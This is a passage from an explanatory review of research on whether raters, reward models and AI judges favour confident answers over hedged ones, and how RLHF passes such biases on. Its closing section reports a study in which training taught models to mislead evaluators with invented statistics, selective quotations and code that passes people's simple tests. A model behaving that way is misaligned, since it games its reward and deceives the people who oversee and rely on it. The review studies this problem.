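| PKU-SafeRLHF | Hedging instead of direct, assertive statements | +3 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Definitive answer or guidance instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 | 12% |

Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, had the largest penalty for caution. Reddit users, who were voting on comments rather than grading a chatbot, also favoured definitive answers. PRISM's raters discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and marked down both answers that took a firm side and answers that took no position. On such subjects, a definitive answer may lose because it seems partisan rather than because it sounds sure.

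This evidence is weaker for HH-RLHF than for Chatbot Arena. The discovered features achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The list of features that produced the −14 therefore omits most of what made raters choose one HH-RLHF answer over another.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because they expected correctness to dominate the choices on those questions, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their results therefore mostly cover advice, opinion and conversation, and can't show whether a rater asked about Australia's capital would choose a plain but wrong "Sydney" over a hedged "Canberra".

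### Hedging or failing to answer?

Most of the features with a clear penalty combine doubt with something else. The HH-RLHF feature includes deflection, and the first PRISM feature describes uncertainty *instead of* an answer. A user who asks for a recipe and gets "I'm not sure what you mean" has good reason to prefer the other reply, even if the tone doesn't bother them. Outright refusals carry a 31-point penalty on Chatbot Arena, the largest of any feature. The penalty that Hosking and colleagues found for cautious answers was ambiguous for the same reason.

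PKU-SafeRLHF is the only dataset where the algorithm found a feature for hedging without refusal, and that feature had no clear effect. Only seven of the dataset's 16 features were statistically significant, though nine had effects of at least 8 points, so the hedging feature's +3 is probably indistinguishable from zero. Definitive answers did better when the alternative was hedging *or refusing*, which suggests that raters mind a missing answer more than a doubtful tone. However, PKU-SafeRLHF was built for safety training and contains many harmful requests, and raters may welcome tentative replies to those but not to trivia questions.

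The method may contribute to this mixing. With only 32 features for a whole dataset, a phrase as short as "I'm not entirely sure, but" is unlikely to get its own feature, and will probably share one with the refusals and evasions it often accompanies. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) selects features by how well they help a language model reproduce the original text. That criterion could also leave out hedges, because five words make little difference to how predictable a long answer is.

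### Errors in the labels

Regressions that include a truthfulness label, like Sharma and colleagues', are meant to separate tone from correctness, but the accuracy of the labels limits how well they can do so. Suppose that raters care only about correctness and, in pairs with one right and one wrong answer, choose the right one 80% of the time. Suppose also that the right answer is more assertive in 70% of these pairs, and that the labelling model ignores tone but labels the right answer as more truthful only 75% of the time.

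When the model labels answer A as more truthful, raters choose A in 73% of pairs if A is also more assertive, but in only 54% if B is more assertive. The regression gives assertiveness a weight of 0.41 and truthfulness a weight of 0.56, although tone did not influence the raters. Assertiveness gets weight because it carries information about correctness that the faulty labels missed. With perfect labels, raters would choose A in 80% of pairs regardless of which answer was more assertive, and the weight for assertiveness would be zero.

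A labelling model that is swayed by tone causes the opposite error. If GPT-4 tends to label the more confident answer as more truthful, the regression attributes to truthfulness some of the preference that tone caused. If the two labels always agreed, the regression couldn't separate their effects. Sharma and colleagues checked labels by hand and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling. That makes careless errors less of a concern, but the two language models could share a bias towards confident wording. Checking the labels on questions with known answers would be a stronger test.

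Ignoring whether the user is right can be just as misleading. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined whether raters favour agreement in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average, but there were many ties, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Some of the apparent preference for flattery was therefore a preference for answers that correctly agreed with the user.

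A penalty for hedging also needs to be checked separately on right and wrong answers. Raters who penalized hedges only in right answers would be following Fein and colleagues' ranking for a sound grader, but if most answers in the dataset were right, their ratings would still give hedging a negative weight. That weight is evidence of bias only if raters also penalize hedges in wrong answers, and none of these three analyses of tone reports the two groups separately.

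### What raters give as their reasons

Asking raters why they chose an answer does not avoid these problems. If someone thinks an answer is more accurate because it sounds sure, they will sincerely name accuracy as the reason. Similarly, Price and Stone's students credited the more confident adviser with more correct forecasts.

Raters also often decide before they have read everything, according to *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The study blurred the text of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs so that participants had to move the mouse over words to read them, and three people judged each pair. Participants rarely skipped words near the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. When they reread anything, the last answer they returned to was usually the one they then chose, perhaps because they were confirming a decision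 they had already made.

The study didn't label tone, but its findings are relevant to hedging. Nearly everyone will notice an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but", while many will miss a factual error in the last sentence.

After each choice, participants picked a reason from a short menu: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. Tone wasn't an option, so a participant who preferred an answer because it sounded surer would have had to pick "other" or one of the listed qualities. Agreement on the choices was low, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants made the same choice as the original HH-RLHF rater 59% of the time. Sharma and colleagues' regression matched the original raters 71% of the time, though on a different sample of pairs. The regression may have matched them more often because it learned habits of theirs that other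 people don't share.

Raters' own explanations are more informative. Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices, and Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations, compared with 33.3% when given random inactive features, so the features do reflect things that raters notice. But the comparison ignored direction, so a complaint about lists and praise for lists both counted as a match for a feature about lists. A match also doesn't show that the stated reason caused the choice, and the researchers note that people struggle to describe their own reasoning accurately.

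Newer datasets have stricter requirements for raters. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair of answers and justified their choices in 10 to 50 words. The instructions encouraged them to check facts online. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience as software engineers. These steps should help raters notice confidently stated errors.

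Nvidia's team then kept the three judgments that agreed most with one another and dropped pairs where even those three differed widely. Agreement in the final dataset was 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect, partly because of this filtering. The filter removes careless and eccentric judgments, but not a bias that most raters share. If two or three raters believe a confident mistake, the filter may discard the judgment of the rater who caught it.

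## Do reward models and AI judges favour confident answers?

Researchers can test what a reward model has learned about tone from preference data by having it score the same answer in two wordings. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models this way. They took questions with known answers, from school maths to general knowledge, and wrote right and wrong answers in the same plain and hedged wordings as the four answers about Australia.

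With r for the score, C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for the added hedge, the ranking they recommend is

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

None of the five models followed it. The table averages their results over four question sets. The last column shows how much less often the right answer outscored an unhedged wrong answer when the right answer was hedged.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong scored above plain wrong | Hedged right scored above plain wrong | Accuracy lost to the hedge (percentage points) |
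|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 |

The average loss in accuracy is 22.6 percentage points. The paper's text gives it as "22.6%", which understates the relative change. The paper's figures imply that Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public leaderboard of reward models when the paper came out, picked the right answer in about 73% of pairs when both answers were plain, but in 46% when the right one was hedged. That is a relative drop of more than a third, to below chance. On the maths questions, it picked a plain wrong answer over a hedged right one almost three times out of four.

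DeBERTa, an older model, lost the least because it had little to lose. It was already at chance on plain answers.

The penalty for hedging a right answer hardly depended on whether the reward model could recognise the answer as right, though recognising it might justify the penalty. When Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the plain answers correctly, it scored the plain right answer above its hedged version in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the question set. When it ranked them wrongly, it did so in 87% to 100% of cases.

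The one exception to the general pattern was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with tempting wrong answers. It scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain one 63% of the time. It also favoured plain wording on questions it got right and hedged wording on questions it got wrong, roughly in line with the recommended ranking. But it penalised hedges heavily on maths, so a reward model's response to tone can vary a lot with the subject.

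### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the bias without retraining the models. They collected activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, using about 500 questions from most of the sets. They took each activation at the last token of the final layer, just before the head turns it into a score. The hedging direction p is the difference of means between the hedged activations (m₊) and the plain ones (m₋), scaled to length 1:

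p = (m₊ − m₋) / |m₊ − m₋|

For any new answer with activation h, they measured how far it extends along this direction, which is the dot product p · h, and subtracted that component:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The strength α is 1 for full removal. The head then computes the score from h′ instead of h.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the head's score is simply the first number. Hedging an answer moves its activation by (−3, 4), a shift of length 5, so p is (−0.6, 0.8). The hedged right answer, at (−1, 5), has a dot product of 0.6 + 4 = 4.6 with p. Subtracting 4.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) leaves (1.76, 1.32), so its score rises from −1 to 1.76. The same calculation for all four answers gives:

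| Answer | Activation | Score | Activation after removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain right | (2, 1) | 2 | (1.76, 1.32) | 1.76 |
| Plain wrong | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.48, 0.36) | 0.48 |
| Hedged right | (−1, 5) | −1 | (1.76, 1.32) | 1.76 |
| Hedged wrong | (−3, 5) | −3 | (0.48, 0.36) | 0.48 |

Before the correction, the plain wrong answer scores higher than the hedged right one. Afterwards, both right answers score higher than both wrong ones. The gap between right and wrong shrinks from 2 to 1.28 because the difference between right and wrong activations partly overlaps the hedging direction. Hedging no longer affects the score, so the two right answers tie and the two wrong answers tie, which is not the recommended ranking. The ties are exact because every hedge in this example shifts the activation in the same direction. In real models the direction varies from answer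 to answer, so hedging still has some effect.

In the real models, the correction almost eliminated the average penalty. The loss of accuracy from hedging the right answer fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Depending on the model, hedged wrong answers now beat plain wrong ones in 46% to 70% of pairs, and hedged right answers beat plain wrong ones in 49% to 75%.

The remaining effect of a hedge also became more sensible. Reward models still scored the plain right answer above the hedged one more often than not on questions they ranked correctly, but on questions they ranked wrongly, they favoured the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. This suggests that the models could partly match tone to their own judgment of an answer, but that a general penalty on hedges had outweighed this ability.

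### What the correction costs

The researchers checked for damage with RewardBench 2, a set of varied prompts with good and bad replies. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in four of the models and fell from 26.4% to 24.2% in DeBERTa. Their formal test could only rule out a loss of more than five points, roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The measured changes were much smaller.

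Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it can stay the same when the size of the scores changes. In one Skywork model, the average score gap between good and bad replies fell from 20.2 to 5.2. Fein and colleagues interpret the narrower gaps as a sign that the correction removed score differences based on surface features. The toy example shows that the correction may also have removed some useful signal.

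A related test, which used stated confidence instead of a hedge, gives clearer evidence of lost information. The researchers appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to right answers and measured how well each reward model's preference for higher confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged. A correction that suits one reward model can therefore harm another, even one from the same family.

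*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with three of the same authors, proves that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to some other bias can all produce the same results on a fixed set of test answers. The differences appear only when a model trains against the corrected scores and starts to write new kinds of answer.

### Why flattery is harder to remove

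Fein and colleagues class the bias against hedges as "low-complexity", along with biases about length and position, because removing one direction eliminates most of it. As a second check, they trained a classifier to tell hedged answers from plain ones by their activations, removed the direction it had found, and trained another. The AUROC fell from between 0.81 and 1.00, depending on the reward model, to between 0.52 and 0.56, which is close to guessing.

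The same method did not fix sycophancy. In this test, the user suggests an answer and the reply either agrees or disagrees. A good reward model should favour agreement when the user is right and disagreement when the user is wrong. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced agreement with correct and mistaken users alike, and sometimes did worse. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate of favouring agreement with a correct user fell from 96% to 28%, while its rate of favouring agreement with a mistaken user rose from 76% to 89%. A classifier trained to distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.77, so the researchers had no clean direction for unwarranted agreement to remove instead.

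The two classifier tests aren't quite parallel. The classifier only had to detect a phrase for hedging, but for flattery it had to tell good agreement from bad, which depends on the facts. Telling hedges on wrong answers from hedges on right ones would be a closer match to the flattery task, and might be just as hard. Much of the difference between "simple" and "complex" may therefore come from the goal chosen for each test. A reward model that ignores hedges is a big improvement on one that punishes them everywhere, although the researchers rank ignoring them only second best. A reward model that ignores whether a reply agrees with the user, however, loses useful information.

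### Is the ranking right?

The ranking already treats a needless hedge as a defect. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think two plus two is four" is a worse answer than "four", and a reward model should score it lower. The ranking doesn't specify how much lower, except that a hedged right answer must stay above the wrong ones, which is hard to dispute for a factual question. The most damaging result, that unhedged wrong answers often beat hedged right ones, depends only on that requirement.

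The preference for hedged wrong answers over plain wrong ones is more open to debate. It makes sense for a grader that isn't certain which answers are wrong. Suppose a plain right answer is worth 1 to the reader, a hedged right one 0.8, a hedged wrong one 0.2 and a plain wrong one 0. If the grader thinks an answer has probability q of being right, the plain version is worth q on average and the hedged version is worth

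0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

The plain version is better when q is above 0.5, and the hedged version is better when q is below it. Other values would move this threshold, but any values that keep the same ranking produce one. A grader that always scores the plain version higher is acting as if every answer were probably right, even the answers it scores low.

The argument assumes that hedging doesn't lower the model's reward beyond these values. In training, a model can learn to hedge to avoid risk if hedged mistakes are penalised less. To prevent this, the method for training image-captioning models in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) penalises hedges such as naming two possible colours for an object. After a free allowance, each additional hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five additional hedges cut it by nearly 40%.

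A hedge can also be evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 64.0% of models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of their unhedged ones. A grader that can't assess the content therefore has some reason to trust a hedged answer less, and a reward model could have learned to penalise hedges from this pattern. But a hedge is only modest evidence, and it should matter less on questions where the grader can judge the answer. The top reward models, however, penalised hedges almost as consistently on those questions as on the others.

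The test's main weakness is that it uses only one phrase to express doubt. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" opens the reply, makes it longer and may be unusual in polished chatbot answers, and the models could be reacting to any of these features rather than to the doubt. Fein and colleagues didn't compare it with a neutral opening of similar length, such as "Thanks for the question". Length may matter, because the same paper shows that newer reward models often mark down correct but long-winded answers. The researchers also didn't test emphatic words like "definitely", so the results concern a penalty for doubt, not a reward for emphasis.

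There is some evidence that the hedging direction generalises beyond one phrase to natural wording. The researchers found 257 cases on RewardBench 2 in which the correction changed the preferred reply, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each reply expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly preferred replies averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40, a difference of less than one point.

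### Early tests of AI judges

Researchers have tested AI judges by changing the wording of answers and counting how many verdicts change. This method works for users who can see only a judge's text and so have no score head from which to remove a direction. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) was the first detailed test. It used GPT-4o to add common hedges or emphatic phrases to answers, and people then checked that the results sounded natural.

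In one part, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and one reply, and decided whether the reply was correct. The table gives the share of GPT-4's right answers that each judge accepted:

| Judge | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
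| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |

GPT-4o rejected an extra 19% of right answers because of a hedge, even though it was given the reference answer. It also caught more wrong answers when they were hedged, 88.6% instead of 82.1%, so the hedge mainly made it stricter. Some of the phrases may have looked like refusals, since one of the paper's examples begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but". On answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, the rate at which GPT-4o accepted right answers fell by only 6.6 points.

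In the other part, judges had no reference and chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. When both were plain, GPT-4o picked the right one 93.3% of the time. When the right one was hedged, this fell to 90.3% against an emphatic wrong response and 88.3% against a plain one. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell much further, from 77.0% to 52.2% and 46.8% respectively. Wrong responses therefore did best when worded plainly, and emphatic phrases slightly reduced a response's chances of being picked. This result fits Fein and colleagues' decision to treat plain answers as the confident ones.

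The effect was large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won only 22.8% of the time.

Nine people also did the task with reference answers, and tone made almost no difference to their accuracy, which was 87.3% on plain and emphatic replies and 87.0% on hedged ones. This result is narrow because they only had to compare a reply with a reference, while the raters in most studies of tone had to work out for themselves what was true. It does show that GPT-4o's errors on the same task were avoidable.

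### Newer judges and confident mistakes

Recent judges do much better when a confident error competes with a hedged truth. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, took questions about common misconceptions and rewrote 500 pairs of answers. The wrong answers got phrases such as "It is definitively established that", and the right ones got phrases such as "It is possible that". The judges had no reference answer. In a separate test, the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions while the right ones had no such support. The researchers also tried adding a warning about the relevant bias to the judge's instructions. These are the shares of pairs in which each judge chose the right answer:

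| Judge | Confident error | Confident error, with warning | Invented sources | Invented sources, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 made five mistakes in 500 pairs. The other two made about 35 to 40, and the warning eliminated roughly half of them, which suggests that tone caused at least some. But the test had no version with both answers in neutral wording, so the total effect of tone is unknown. The test may also be too easy, because it used the emphatic style that earlier judges disliked and took its questions from TruthfulQA, a well-known set from 2022 whose answers the judges may have learned in training.

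For confident errors, asking a judge to review its own verdict for bias worked about as well as a warning. For invented sources, it worked less well than a warning. In these reviews, the judge often identified the citation as fake and the claim as false but still found no bias in its original verdict.

Looking only at verdicts can also miss smaller effects. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) measured how much the probability of a verdict changed when one of two answers was made more assertive. With ordinary prompting, the probability shifted by 0.04 to 0.11. A shift of that size rarely matters when one answer is clearly better, but it can decide a close comparison. With a judging protocol the paper proposes, the shift was at most 0.02.

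Judges may be more sensitive to tone when there is no correct answer to find. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models grade answers to job interview questions on a five-point scale. Each answer had a hedged and a confident version with the same content. The confident versions averaged 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. (The paper's figure of 25.6% is roughly how much higher the confident scores were.) An interviewer might reasonably value confidence for some jobs, so preferring the confident version isn't an error in the same sense as rejecting "Canberra".

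The results on invented sources suggest that apparent support misleads judges more than a confident manner does. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, where 14 models judged answers to questions about images without a reference answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that had no explanation, but only 29.7% of those with an ordinary, plausible one. They also rejected fewer right answers with explanations, so the explanations made them more lenient without clearly changing their ability to tell right from wrong.

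Cai and colleagues then had a model write explanations using 41 persuasion techniques, and other models rated how rhetorical each explanation was. The ratings didn't correlate with how much a technique misled the judges. Vague explanations with no relevant content didn't make judges more lenient either. Rhetoric isn't the same as confident tone, but a judge that responded mainly to style should have responded to it. The effect of explanations also varied by judge. Two judges rejected *more* wrong answers when they came with explanations. The increase was 2 to 6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the kind of explanation, and 6 to 11 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

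### What a reference answer changes

A judge with a reference answer doesn't need to infer correctness from wording, so tone should matter less. No test described above compares the same recent judges on the same confident errors with and without a reference. There is good evidence that references improve judging in general when only one answer is acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge of short factual answers had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and wrong answers) of 0.919 with a reference and 0.645 with neither a reference nor source text. For summaries, which can be written well in many ways, a reference alone didn't help. The judge scored 0.552 with it and 0.565 without it.

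Reference answers mostly help judges avoid accepting wrong answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges with references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, usually because the reference was incomplete. Such a judge is therefore more likely to reject a correct hedged answer than to accept a confident wrong one, which is unlikely. GPT-4o's extra rejections in 2024 were also rejections of correct answers.

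Judges don't always follow the reference answer, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, and the judges tended to grade by what they had learned. This may be harmless if the judge has learned the subject well, or even useful if the reference is wrong. But if the judge has learned the same misconception that appears in the answer, it could accept a confident error despite a correct reference.

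When there is no reference answer, a judge can write its own answer first and compare the reply with it. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this made judges much better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but made their grading worse when their own answer was wrong, because they marked down correct replies that differed from it.

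## What happens when a model is trained on grades that favour confidence?

Developers use a reward model's scores to train chatbots, so a chatbot can learn the biases in those scores. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts with a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers. This model answers thousands of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. If unhedged answers score higher than hedged ones, hedges should become rarer whether or not the answers improve.

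Hosking and colleagues compared two chatbots and found that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command at the same quality. This suggested the effect but couldn't isolate it. Stronger tests compare one model before and after training, or change a single part of the reward.

### How training magnifies a small preference

A model trained on reward alone can drift into whatever odd text the reward model happens to score highest. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength called β. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal end point of this training. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

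old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's score. If one version of an answer scores d points above another, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by e^(d/β).

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Canberra 60% of the time and Sydney 40%, and hedges half of its answers for each city. The reward model scores plain answers 0.6 points higher than hedged ones but scores the two cities the same. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of plain wording by e³, or about 20. The share of hedged answers falls from 50% to 5%, while accuracy stays at 60%.

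If the reward model also gives right answers 0.4 points more than wrong ones, accuracy rises to 92%, but 95% of the remaining wrong answers are plain. A developer who checked only accuracy would see a large improvement and miss that almost none of the errors now carry a warning. Real training usually stops short of this end point, so the example shows the direction of the change better than its size.

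### High and low confidence on the same answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for a bias towards confidence both in reward models and in the chatbots trained on them. They studied stated confidence, not tone. They took RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a better ("chosen") and a worse ("rejected") answer, and added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the end of the answers. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones from 0 to 3. An instruction before the prompt explained the scale. They compared answers under four conditions:

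| Condition | First answer | Second answer | Sound preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Chosen, no score | Rejected, no score | First |
| Chosen only | Chosen, high score | Chosen, low score | First |
| Rejected only | Rejected, high score | Rejected, low score | Second |
| Reversed | Chosen, low score | Rejected, high score | First |

On the original pairs, the reward models usually preferred the chosen answer. When two copies of an answer differed only in their confidence score, the models preferred the copy with the high score, even if it was a rejected answer. When the rejected answer had a high score and the chosen answer a low one, they preferred the rejected answer much more often than they had without the scores. Every reward model in the study showed this bias to some degree, but it was weaker when the researchers left out the instruction that explained the scale.

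Preferring high confidence on a chosen answer is reasonable, so the clearest sign of a fault is preferring it on a rejected answer. A rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong, though. One of them is a sensible explanation of how to clean a car, and a confidence of 2 out of 10 would be too low for it. The test shows that the reward models didn't match confidence to quality, but some of the preferences it counts as faults may be defensible.

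Leng and colleagues also compared two public chatbots with earlier versions of the same models, from before preference training. One chatbot was trained with PPO and the other with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions, the earlier versions gave a spread of ratings, while the trained versions gave mostly high ones. The pattern held on five other sets of questions. It is consistent with the bias in the reward models, but preference data rarely contains confidence scores, so the bias had few opportunities to affect training directly.

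### Two remedies

The first remedy retrains the reward model. Leng and colleagues made four versions of each preference pair, with a high and a low confidence score on both the chosen and the rejected answer, and then minimised this loss:

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The first term falls when high confidence raises the score of a chosen answer, and the second falls when high confidence lowers the score of a rejected one. If raters choose a given kind of answer 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when the high-confidence version outscores the low-confidence one by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. At 50%, the loss is lowest when the gap is zero. So the reward model can learn to favour confidence only for answers that people would probably choose.

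The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It first removes the confidence line from the answer, so that the number can't influence the reward model, and gets a score r₀. The adjusted reward is

r = r₀ + w(r₀ − average)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, w is a strength that the researchers set to 2, and the average is a running average of recent scores. Suppose an answer scores 1 when the average is 2, and the model gave it a confidence of 0.9. The adjusted reward is 1 + 2 × (−1) × 0.4 = 0.2. With a confidence of 0.1, the same answer would get 1.8.

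With w at 2, the formula multiplies an answer's distance from the average by 2s, so higher stated confidence increases both the gain from an above-average answer and the loss from a below-average one. A model therefore gains most by stating full confidence when the answer's expected score is above average and zero confidence otherwise. It never gains by stating an intermediate value such as 0.7. Any improvement in calibration probably depends on training ending before the model states only full or zero confidence.

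Neither remedy needs an answer key, so both can be used on open-ended prompts. But they rely on human preferences or the reward model's own scores as a substitute for correctness. If the reward model underrates correct answers that are hedged, the second remedy would push the chatbot to report low confidence in them. Removing the confidence line eliminates the effect of the number but not the effect of the wording.

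### What the remedies changed

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 20,000 prompts. In ordinary training, none of the prompts asked for a confidence score. For both remedies, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. As a control, they also ran ordinary training with these requests and the original reward model. The table averages the results over six question sets on which the models had to answer without showing any working:

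| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | Estimated average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.43 | 51% | 0.55 | 94% |
| Ordinary | 0.41 | 54% | 0.55 | 95% |
| Ordinary, with confidence requests | 0.46 | 54% | 0.51 | 100% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.37 | 54% | 0.56 | 92% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.33 | 54% | 0.54 | 87% |

The last column adds calibration error to accuracy. The sum equals the model's average stated confidence if the model is overconfident at every level, and is slightly higher than that if the model is sometimes underconfident.

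Ordinary training reduced calibration error on four of the six question sets in these results, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse. The models became more accurate, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy even though confidence rose slightly. The effect was larger when the models could reason step by step on school maths problems. Accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, while estimated confidence rose from 98% to almost 100%. Calibration error alone can therefore fail to show that a model is becoming more likely to claim certainty.

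The control run is the best evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the trained model. When training included confidence scores graded by the original reward model, the chatbot claimed nearly full confidence on everything. On two of the question sets, the figures imply that it gave 10 out of 10 every time. Its stated confidence was then useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Both remedies prevented this and kept accuracy about the same as in ordinary training. The largest gain was on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, where the adjusted reward cut calibration error from 0.17 under ordinary training to 0.05. The remedies mostly fixed the easier half of the problem by lowering the chatbots' stated confidence overall. The average AUROC hardly moved, meaning that the chatbots' confidence scores were barely better at separating right answers from wrong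 ones.

A DPO version of the first remedy did somewhat better. In Mistral 7B, it raised the average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61 and lowered the average calibration error from 0.40 to 0.26.

Strengthening the correction by raising w from 0.5 to 2 cut calibration error on CommonsenseQA from 0.16 to 0.05, but slightly lowered the model's score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult technical requests, from 14.7 to 13.7. Combining the two remedies worked worse than using either alone, with a calibration error of 0.18 on CommonsenseQA.

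These experiments show that training can pass on a reward model's bias towards high confidence numbers when the training answers include such numbers. They did not measure hedges or assertive wording. Every answer has a tone, so a reward model that penalises hedges, as those tested by Fein and colleagues did, has far more chances to influence tone, but these experiments don't show whether the effect would be as large.

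### Training that makes errors more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training changes people's ability to judge a model's answers on two tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question answering had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a coding model wrote programs to solve hard problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

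The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. The coding model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests. Each model's accuracy barely changed, but evaluators accepted its answers more often and made more mistakes about them:

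| Task and reward | Rise in acceptance (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The story questions had two options, so the model picked the same wrong answer both times and only its argument changed. Something in the new arguments must have made people more likely to accept that answer.

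Confident wording is one possible explanation, but Wen and colleagues didn't measure it, and most of the changes they describe are of other kinds. The trained story model supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, which change the apparent evidence for an answer. Its fallacies were also harder to spot, and it argued more consistently, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. This is closer to persuasive writing, but a consistent argument can be tentative in tone. In one of the paper's examples, the model's argument opens with the same mild "I think Answer B is right" before and after training, but the later version adds economic figures, and an evaluator cited "statistics" as a reason to agree.

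In the coding tasks, trained models wrote wrong programs that passed the evaluators' own tests, avoided the kinds of mistake that people look for first, and produced code that was hard to follow. None of these tactics involved tone. The paper is therefore evidence that training on imperfect grades can make errors more convincing, but not that confident wording convinces people.

### The probe test

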